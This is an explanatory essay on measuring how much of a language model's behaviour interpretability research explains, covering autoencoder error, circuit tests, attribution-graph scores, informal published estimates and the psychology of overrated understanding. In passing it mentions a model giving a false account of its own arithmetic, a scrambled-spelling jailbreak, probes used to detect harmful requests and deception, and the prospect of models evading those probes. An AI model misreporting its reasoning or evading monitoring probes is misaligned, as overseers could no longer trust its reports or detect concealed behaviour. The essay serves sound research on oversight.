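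Researchers call the variance that autoencoders leave unexplained "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is just noise. For several open models, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the autoencoder's error, x − x̂, from the original activation x. The formula would have failed if the error were pure noise, but it predicted about half of the error itself and over 90% of the error's size, although the figures varied by layer and autoencoder.

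The predictable half may consist partly of features that a bigger dictionary would learn. The other half is more worrying. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed, and it raised the loss in proportion to its size. If that trend holds, researchers cannot reach 100% by enlarging the dictionary. Engels and colleagues somewhat reduced this unpredictable half by using autoencoders from earlier layers. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so an average over all text hides where the failures are.

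### Circuit tests

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network, while a circuit test checks which parts of the network produce a behaviour. To run the test, a researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and compares the circuit's performance with the full model's.

The classic example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who found it, proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a later critique, sets out the first of them, faithfulness, as the requirement that

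|F(C) − F(M)|

should be small. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F measures performance on the task, for instance the average gap between the model's raw score for "Mary" and its score for "John".

Faithfulness alone misses backup parts. Take the two redundant heads A and B from before, either of which can do the whole job. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, but someone who used it to predict what happens when A breaks would be wrong, because in the real network B takes over. The second criterion, completeness, deals with this. For every set of components K in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave similar performance. The third, minimality, excludes passengers. Every component must make a large difference to performance after the removal of some set of the others. (That last condition protects backups, which make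 no difference while the part they back up is still working.)

Checking completeness exhaustively is impractical for all but small circuits. A circuit of 30 components has over a billion subsets, so researchers can only search for subsets that show the circuit is incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead distinguishes three ways in which components combine: either of two inputs is enough in an OR, both are necessary in an AND, and each contributes its own amount in an ADDER. Researchers who start with the intact network and corrupt one input at a time will find both inputs of an AND, because losing either one breaks it, but will miss both inputs of an OR. If they start with a corrupted network and restore one input at a time, they will find the OR and miss the AND. The paper's method combines the two procedures to recover all three arrangements.

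The scores also depend on how the researcher removes the rest of the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Miller and colleagues in which faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. The scores depend on the choice of F too. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the head of the model's output distribution (its most probable next words). A researcher who looked only at those words might conclude that this small part accounts for nearly all of the model's behaviour.

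Circuit size is another arbitrary choice, since a larger circuit is usually more faithful. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public leaderboard for methods that find circuits automatically, therefore scores each method over a range of sizes. One of its two measures rewards circuits that do the task well, and the other penalises any difference from the full model's behaviour, even when the circuit does the task better.

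Even a perfect score on all of these measures would show only that the mechanism had been located. Ameisen and colleagues point out that many automatic methods isolate the important components without interpreting them.

### Causal scrubbing and proofs

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of intermediate steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The researcher then works back from the output to the input, swapping in activations from new texts at every step. If the average loss barely changes, the differences between the texts that the explanation ignores didn't matter much to those parts.

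A vague explanation can allow few swaps, which makes the test less demanding. In the extreme case, where no two texts count as equivalent, the researcher swaps nothing and the explanation scores 100%. Two mistakes can also push the loss in opposite directions and cancel. A bad result is therefore strong evidence against an explanation, but after a good result somebody still has to judge how severe the test was. In the induction-head experiments, for example, the more general hypothesis scored much higher, but the scores don't show whether it described the heads better or was just tested less severely.

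Compact proofs give a guaranteed minimum instead of an average. Take an invented network that receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and should output the larger. There are 10,000 possible pairs. Suppose that a researcher has an explanation: the network pays more attention to larger numbers, and copies whichever number it attends to. A program can check that attention rises from each number to the next, and that the network copies each number correctly. That takes about 200 checks instead of 10,000. If the program can't guarantee the right choice when the two numbers differ by only one, it must count all 198 such pairs as possible failures, and the proven accuracy is at least

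(10,000 − 198) / 10,000 = 98.02%

The network may in fact get every pair right. The proof gives only a floor.

In large models, the accuracy that a proof can guarantee falls to the level of guessing, even if the explanation is essentially right. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that no explanation covers, and a proof has to allow for the case where they all reduce accuracy at once. These worst-case allowances add up across the layers of a deep network.

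Some researchers prefer to change what they have to explain. In weight-sparse training, a developer forces most of the weights to zero as the network learns, so that each part connects to few others and the circuits are easier to read. The share explained then applies only to the new network, and an ordinary one may not work the same way. Parameter decomposition starts from an existing network and splits its weights, rather than its activations, into pieces, aiming for only a few to matter for any one input. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues described the initial successes of this line of work as small-scale.

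None of these tests has become the standard. In their November 2026 review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still see a need for standardised evaluation and propose a framework with five dimensions. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

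Attribution graphs come closest to what people imagine when they ask how much of a model's answer has an explanation. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one predicted word. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

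A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers contain the attention heads, and layers called MLPs, which hold most of the neurons, process the information at each position. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds activations from themselves, while a transcoder, as the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains, takes the input to an MLP and learns to approximate its output. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, so the predicted output of the MLP at layer l is

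ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ

where a₁ is the list of feature activities at layer 1, and W₁→ₗ is the table of weights that turns them into a contribution to layer l.

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP produces a replacement model, and running this model on its own is the hardest test in the paper. With 10 million features, the replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token (a word or word fragment) as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded easy tokens by keeping only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Matching half the tokens is a strong result for such a drastic substitution, but it also shows how errors compound, since a small discrepancy in one layer becomes part of the input to the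 next.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They calculate the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as an error node. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, from the original model and hold them constant. The match is not evidence of understanding, because the researchers added back everything they had failed to explain.

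Freezing the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations makes the direct effect of one feature on another equal to a·w, where a is the first feature's activity and w is a fixed weight for that prompt. The products arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can draw an arrow for each product and account for all of that input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output and delete the weakest, which usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the behaviour explained by 20%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses a similar method, instead computes arrows for only the 7,500 most influential features. People then label the remaining features and group related ones. Finally, the researchers test the diagram on the original model. For the Dallas prompt,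 Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so even this well-known circuit is a simplification.

### How a graph gets its score

To score a graph, researchers need to know how much each node influences the output through every possible route. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows and scale them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of direct influences, then A² covers the routes with two steps, A³ those with three, and the total influence is

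B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way back to the words of the prompt through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit. It looks at the inputs to each node, finds the fraction that don't come from error nodes, and averages these fractions, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. (Circuit completeness, the criterion about removing subsets, is unrelated.)

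The completeness and replacement scores of the same graph can differ widely. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node, the chain's completeness is 0.90 at any length. Its replacement score is 0.9 raised to the number of steps, which is 0.81 for two steps and 0.59 for five.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building such graphs, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) have since reported scores for open models.

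| Source | Model and transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model, cross-layer, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Same model and prompt, a separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer, approximate | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, cross-layer, 100 prompts | 0.902 | 0.617 |

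The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the models, prompts and settings differ, and the top two describe a single prompt about telephoning a patent examiner. The bottom row is the most useful for anyone who wants a headline figure. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder leaves 27.07% of the variance unexplained, so one piece of work on one model yields 73%, 90% and 62%. The last two are close to what a five-step chain like the one above would give. The 73% is an average over layers that vary widely in difficulty. In a version of the transcoder that gave every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. The improved version, which moves features to where they help most, reduced the unexplained share in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

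The first two rows show why researchers prefer cross-layer transcoders. Completeness is almost the same, but separate transcoders produce longer chains, where errors can enter at more points. On another prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. The shorter path isn't necessarily the correct one, though. When the model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through the layers, and the cross-layer graph did not show this. If the original model really works that way, the cross-layer graph describes it less accurately despite its better score.

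Attention causes a more serious blind spot. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", an induction head can supply the missing "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt shows only that "Sally" in the text led to "Sally" in the output, because the researchers took the attention pattern as given. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise showed the model picking out the option marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Frozen attention doesn't create error nodes, so neither score falls when the most interesting step is missing. The default graphs also omit inactive features, though the model sometimes answers a question because something has switched off a "can't answer" feature.

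The arrows predict a good deal about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time over 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence in the graph. When they disturbed the repaired replacement model and the original in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean changes in exactly the same direction). The agreement got much worse over further layers. Some of the agreement is close to automatic, because freezing the attention patterns nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next. Knock-on effects are a better test, and the researchers often had to push a feature well below zero, rather than just switch it off, to change the output clearly.

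### The judgements inside the measurements

A feature counts towards completeness whether or not anybody knows what it means, so a graph could in principle score 0.95 with no labels. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) partly addresses this by recalculating both scores with credit only for features that belong to a named group, of which there are typically 30 to 50 per graph. The recalculated scores measure understanding much better, but they depend on the names being right.

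Feature labels are often wrong, even where checking is easy. For sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 problems, showing exactly what it does on them. They had made numerous mistakes when they first labelled the features from example texts, which is the usual method. For example, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They remark that the problem must be much worse for features that distinguish dozens of shades of refusal.

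Labels can also be too broad. Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve, so each "say 'during'" feature must mean something narrower than its label. They call the labels in their diagrams very rough. They fixed the labels and groups before running the intervention experiments, which stopped them from adjusting their explanation to fit the results, but the labels could still be vague.

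Somebody also has to decide when a graph makes sense. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues produced versions of the same graph with 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes, and completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.83, 0.70 and 0.58. The smallest is by far the easiest to read, and the researchers say they chose the default, 55, by hand. They also tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the technique to a model that also takes images, relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score the simplified diagrams that readers look at, because those leave out parts that are necessary but dull. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a judgement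 that includes all of these decisions.

The choice of inputs is also a judgement, and it's easy to overlook because papers usually report it among the minor details. Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them the first token of a text, from both training and evaluation, which is a sensible precaution given what Delisle and Tan found. Engels and colleagues used only tokens after the 200th in each passage, because earlier ones are easier to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues scored their graphs on 260 short extracts that the model completed correctly. These choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but together they mean that the published shares apply to selected, mostly ordinary text, while people who ask about safety tend to have other text in mind. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, disguised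 with scrambled spelling, for password-stealing malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal.

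## Figures given so far without a formal procedure

People who give a figure for how well researchers understand neural networks usually do so in passing, in a paper's introduction, an interview or a web page. The figures range from one five-thousandth to a quarter, but they mostly refer to different quantities.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that attribution graphs had given them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This figure is the closest to the research because it describes their own work, and its denominator, the number of prompts tried, can at least be counted. They warned that the share is difficult to quantify precisely, and gave no range.

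*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose the prompts themselves, and they describe the cases in the paper as a biased sample shaped by the limitations of their tools. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they had explained, and nobody knows what the fraction would be for a random selection of real users' requests.

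Satisfying insight into a prompt is also much less than a full account of it. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts. Neither puts a number on the fraction. Suppose it were a tenth for the successful prompts and zero for the others. If every prompt involved the same amount of computation, the share of computation explained would be

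0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5%

The same researchers could then report 25% or 2.5%, and both would be true.

Some of what a satisfying graph leaves unexplored is dull. When the model adds two numbers, many active features seem to represent only that the text is about mathematics, and many others make the next word more likely to be a number. The model needs these features, but they don't determine which number it gives. A researcher can ignore them when studying how the model adds, but has to count them when calculating the share of computation explained.

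The same paper gives a second informal figure. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with it, and the researchers found features for such planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other half the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not always plan. The figure could therefore reflect either how often the transcoder detects planning or how often the model plans.

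An outsider could check the one-quarter figure with the full list of prompts, including the failures, and a rule for what counts as a satisfying result. Lindsey and colleagues say that a reader can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours, although follow-up experiments can take longer. At two hours each, one trained reader could grade 100 graphs in five working weeks. Having two readers grade the graphs separately would also show how much the figure depends on the reader.

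### A fraction of the way there

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the lowest figures, a guess that interpretability has come between 1/5,000th and 1/50th of the way (0.02% to 2%) to being able to tackle the big problems in AI.

The denominator here is a future state of the field, and it has no unit. Progress could be measured in years, money or the number of mechanisms the field can explain, and 1/50th of the way could mean something very different in each. The hundredfold range shows that the authors are unsure, but they attach no probability to it, so a reader can't tell how surprised they would be if the true figure were 1/20th. No one can check the guess until the big problems are solved, and perhaps not even then.

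The authors also compare modern networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They say its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if someone changed one. By comparison, they put what interpretability researchers have managed to understand about modern networks at less than a thousandth. They say they did not calculate this figure but stand by it.

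Deep Blue sets an unusually strict standard, under which a number is explained only if it means one thing and nothing else. In a language model, many concepts share the same neurons, so most neurons may never meet this standard, however well researchers understand the features that the neurons jointly represent. The share of individually explained numbers could therefore stay near zero while researchers learned a great deal about how the model works.

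An example on the site shows how much the standard matters. Transluce, an independent research lab, gathered statistics on which words and sentences most strongly activated each position in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, the summaries linked some of the most active positions to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

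Transluce had explained nearly all positions, if a position counts as explained once it has a summary. Eliezer Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that knowing something related to millions of positions is different from knowing everything about the meaning of one, and by that standard the explained share was still about zero.

### Ten per cent, without a method

Longterm Wiki's *Interpretability Coverage* defines coverage as the fraction of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain and understand. It estimates coverage at 8–12% for frontier models in 2025, with a median of 10%. The page describes no panel or calculation behind these figures, although a range and a median suggest that someone elicited or calculated a distribution. It also doesn't say how likely the true value is to fall inside the range.

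The page cites research on extracting features, but its published range of 8–12% doesn't follow from those numbers. According to the page, researchers have extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, out of an estimated 100 million to 1 billion that would be sufficient, which gives 3.4% to 34%. For GPT-4, its figures are 16 million features out of a sufficient 1 to 10 billion, which gives 0.16% to 1.6%. The published range is far narrower than these inputs allow, and the inputs are themselves partly guesses.

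The page also uses other denominators. It estimates that researchers understand less than 5% of the ways features combine. One table puts the share of safety-relevant features identified at 30–40%, while elsewhere the page calls a very similar share unknown but probably below 50%. It forecasts with high confidence that coverage will reach 15–25% in 2025–2026, but without a procedure for measuring coverage, no result could show the forecast to be wrong.

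Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field at Anthropic, was more cautious. In a July 2024 passage that the page quotes, he said that researchers were probably extracting "only a small fraction of the features" and that an enormous number of rare ones remained out of reach. He gave no percentage. Nothing on the page shows that the 10% figure, though it sounds more informative, was based on more knowledge than Olah had.

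### Detection rates and targets

Some percentages from interpretability research measure something other than understanding. In his interview with Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin mentioned an experiment in which probes detected harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to tell whether they contain particular information. Nanda said the description was technically true but sounded more impressive than it should. The probes detected whether the model represented a user's request as harmful, not whether the model intended harm. Also, not many people had yet tried to evade the probes.

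Researchers can reach a detection rate of 99.9% and still know very little about the mechanism. The prompts in this experiment included jailbreaks, which trick a model into complying with requests it should refuse. The probes showed that the model still recognised these requests as harmful but helped anyway. To explain the behaviour, researchers would also need to know why recognising the harm didn't lead the model to refuse.

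Targets can also be mistaken for estimates, because people state both in the same units. The 99.9% that Nanda mentioned in the 2023 debate, for example, was a requirement that no one had met. In the later interview he described the same goal without a number, as understanding so much of a model that too little was left over to hide deception. He no longer expects this, and said that full understanding of models "hasn't really panned out".

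### What a large survey asked

The largest group of experts to answer a related question took part in a survey by the research organisation AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. In autumn 2023, 912 of them considered whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 will be able to know "the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". According to the question's wording, this means the AI correctly describes its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision is right. The median answer was "unlikely" (a probability of 10–40%), and only 20% of respondents gave it better than even odds.

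Anthropic gives an example that would fail this test. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path in the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude instead describes the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers can explain this calculation fairly well even though Claude's own account is false, so the survey question doesn't measure the share of behaviour explained. Researchers could explain far more of a network without its descriptions of itself becoming any more accurate.

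Answers of 10–40% are also probabilities that something will be possible, not shares of behaviour. A respondent who says 25% doesn't mean that users will know the true reasons for a quarter of an AI's choices. Even in 2028, settling the question will require somebody to know how a system really made its choices, in order to judge whether it described them correctly.

About 650 people in the survey answered a similar question about 2043, and their median answer was an "even chance", or 40–60%. The 2043 question was about whether at least some state-of-the-art systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, while the 2028 question was about typical systems. One unusually transparent system would be enough for a yes in 2043, so the probability could be higher than for 2028 even if respondents expected no progress in between.

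Wording also affected other answers in the survey. Respondents asked how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked for the years matching given probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and add that their respondents are experts in AI research, with no known skill at forecasting. Only 15% of those invited took part, though the survey's journal version, co-written by Korzekwa, found that most groups responded at similar rates.

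AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026, analysing 1,580 responses from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the survey's results on timelines and risks but none on the reasons for AI systems' choices. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it uses to find people to invite. This would be a serious gap in a survey about interpretability. Anthropic, for instance, published its work on attribution graphs on its own website.

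### Why the figures cannot be averaged

| Figure | Whose judgement | Share or probability of what | Uncertainty given | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts they tried that gave satisfying insight | Called hard to quantify; no range | Yes, with the list of prompts and a grading rule |
| About 50% | Lindsey and colleagues | Poems in which they found planned words | Two possible reasons for the rest | Partly, by repeating the work with better tools |
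| 0.02–2% | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Progress needed to tackle the big problems in AI | Wide range, no probability | No |
| Under 0.1% | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The understanding Deep Blue's engineers had of their program | None; not calculated | Not without a way to measure understanding |
| 8–12% | Longterm Wiki, no panel described | Behaviour of frontier models | Range and median, no probability | Not without a method |
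| 99.9% | Wiblin, describing an experiment to Nanda | Harmful requests that probes detected | None; Nanda urged caution | Yes, by repeating the test |
| 10–40% | 912 AI researchers | Probability that users can know an AI's true reasons in 2028 | Spread of answers | Partly, from 2028 |

The average of 25%, 0.2% (the middle of the site's range on a logarithmic scale), 0.1% and 10% is about 9%, but it isn't a meaningful compromise between optimists and pessimists because the figures don't share a common measure. The first is a percentage of prompts, the second measures progress towards a goal, the third is based on a comparison of networks with a chess program, and the fourth has no stated method.

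One person could consistently accept the first three figures. She might agree that a quarter of the prompts gave Lindsey and colleagues some satisfying insight, that the field has come 1/500th of the way to solving the big problems, and that nobody understands a language model even a thousandth as well as IBM's engineers understood Deep Blue. So figures can differ by a factor of 250 or more without any disagreement about the facts.

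Differences in denominator don't account for all of the spread. The guess of 1/50th to 1/5,000th has a single denominator, however loosely defined, and still covers a factor of 100. The site's writers and the researchers at Anthropic may also disagree about how much the graphs reveal. To find out, somebody would have to ask them all to estimate the same quantity, such as the share of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts on which an attribution graph correctly predicts the effect of an intervention.

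## How well people judge the extent of their own understanding

Experts can misjudge their own understanding even when the organisers have defined exactly what to estimate. Psychologists have measured this error mostly in people explaining everyday things such as zips and locks. The evidence about interpretability researchers is less direct and comes from explanations that looked convincing but later failed, and from how much people agree when judging the same explanation.

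### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand how things work, an error that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). In their first study, 16 graduate students rated how well they understood a list of devices, including a zip, a cylinder lock and a helicopter, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Next, they answered a harder question, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave a third rating. The average rating began near the middle of the scale and fell by roughly one point over these steps, as the students found out how little they could write down.

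Rozenblit and Keil found similar falls among undergraduates at Yale and at a less selective university. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) later found a similar fall when they asked people about government policies, such as a carbon-trading scheme.

The illusion of explanatory depth was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. Someone trying to name a capital city finds out at once whether she can, but there is no obvious point at which an explanation is complete. The illusion was strongest for devices with visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they could work out by looking at a device for what they already know. Interpretability researchers may make the same mistake, since they can look up any weight or activation.

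Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. People learn nothing about how snow forms by trying to explain a zip, so part of the drop in ratings may come from a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of particular gaps. An expert who fails to explain one circuit could then underrate her understanding of other circuits that she knows well.

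### Whether training helps

Scientists may also overestimate how well they understand things, although their practice at explaining ought to make them better at noticing gaps. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that formal scientists "may not be so different". *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that the illusion may affect scientific thinking too. This is a reasonable inference, but the experiments behind it tested ordinary people, not scientists.

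In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Keil found that people with more education judged their understanding of familiar topics fairly accurately but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject. Fisher and Keil attributed this to people not noticing how much detail they had forgotten. The result may not apply to a circuit that a researcher worked on last week, but it seems more likely to apply to the papers she read two years ago, which she would rely on for most of an estimate about a whole network.

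A panel member would also rely on other people's knowledge. In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil argues that people supplement their sketchy knowledge by drawing on the division of cognitive labour, which means knowing who knows what. If the question is how much researchers have collectively explained, she is right to count her colleagues' work. But she may assume that a colleague has worked out the details of some mechanism while he assumes that she has. Both would then count the mechanism as explained even though nobody could write down the explanation.

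### A chip that engineers already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested methods rather than people. They applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could see what the techniques missed. They recorded its 3,510 transistors while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

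One technique was to remove transistors one at a time, much as interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network. Some removals made no difference, others stopped all three games, and a few stopped only one. Each transistor in that last group does something basic, such as a small part of an addition, that only one of the games happened to depend on. Someone who didn't know the design might wrongly conclude that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong.

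Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them was designed to represent brightness. Other analyses found real signals, including the clock that synchronises the chip's operations. But none of the techniques revealed the chip's basic organisation, in which one part fetches and decodes instructions, others hold numbers, and another does arithmetic.

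More data would not have helped, because the simulation already gave a complete, noise-free record of every transistor. Researchers have the same kind of access to a neural network. The study can't show how much interpretability methods miss, because Jonas and Kording didn't test tools such as sparse autoencoders, and a trained network differs from a chip that people designed. It does show that researchers can collect many sound findings about a system without learning how it is organised, so the number of findings is a poor guide to how much they have explained.

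### Convincing explanations that failed

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported an early case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. Within one collection of texts, a neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme, but the theme could be different in another collection. A researcher who looked at only one collection would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

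Experiments that change the network's activity are a stronger test, but they can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, 2023) examines one in which the researcher copies activity along a chosen direction in activation space from one prompt to another. If the output changes to match, the direction seems to carry the relevant information.

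To see how this can go wrong, take an invented network in which two activations, u and v, sit side by side. The first is 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, though later layers would respond if it changed. A plural sentence therefore gives (1, 0) and a singular one gives (−1, 0). Suppose the researcher copies activity from the plural sentence to the singular one along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The singular sentence's activations become

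(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The copying raises v from 0 to 1, which changes the output, so the diagonal looks like the place where the network represents plurals. But on ordinary text, the network uses neither u nor v for this purpose. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov and his co-authors had defined an illusion so broadly that the term also covers explanations most researchers would accept.

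Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) gather further examples from the literature in *Position*. Some edits to models reverted when researchers paraphrased the prompt. Probes failed on data that differed from their training data. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly produced the output, stayed stable after researchers randomised the model's parameters, so they can't have depended much on what the model had learned.

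A problem with a feature can go unnoticed even when its label fits every example. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a case that an expert found while testing their tool for checking the labels of sparse autoencoder features. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded to "state". Each made sense on its own, but when the expert compared them, the first appeared to cover every "sta" word except "state". This suggests that the autoencoder had split one pattern in an arbitrary place.

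Researchers noticed these cases because the explanations turned out to be wrong, so the cases are not evidence of how often a convincing explanation fails. But they show that an explanation can persuade a careful person and fit the available data and still be wrong.

### How far raters agree

Another way to assess people's judgement is to have several people rate the same explanations. Their ratings can differ in how strict they are or in how they rank the explanations. Suppose one rater gives three explanations 5, 4 and 3, and a second gives them 4, 3 and 2. The second rater is consistently one point stricter, so adding one point to each of the second rater's scores makes the two agree perfectly. If a third rater gives 3, 5 and 4, no such adjustment can make her scores match the first rater's, because they disagree about which explanation is best.

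*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the Manifestation Unit Protocol, which stores facts about the parts of a network so that a language model can answer questions about them. For each of two small image networks, nine people, ranging from beginners to experts, rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness and usefulness. Although 76–78% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other, the intraclass correlation averaged 0.066 for one network and 0.060 for the other. This correlation is the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between the things rated, rather than from the raters or from noise.

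Chouman and colleagues attribute the low correlation to strictness and say that the raters still agreed on relative quality. Experts gave scores about 0.4 points lower than beginners did for one network and 0.65 lower for the other.

Their own figures suggest otherwise. About 45% of pairs of ratings differed by one point and 22–24% by two or more, so the average squared difference was at least 1.3. If each of the three levels of expertise had the same number of raters, differences between levels account for at most about 0.17 of that. Individual raters may also have had their own offsets, which the published averages don't show. But raters also agreed little on the order of the seven qualities. Kendall's W, which measures this agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.26 for one network and 0.083 for the other.

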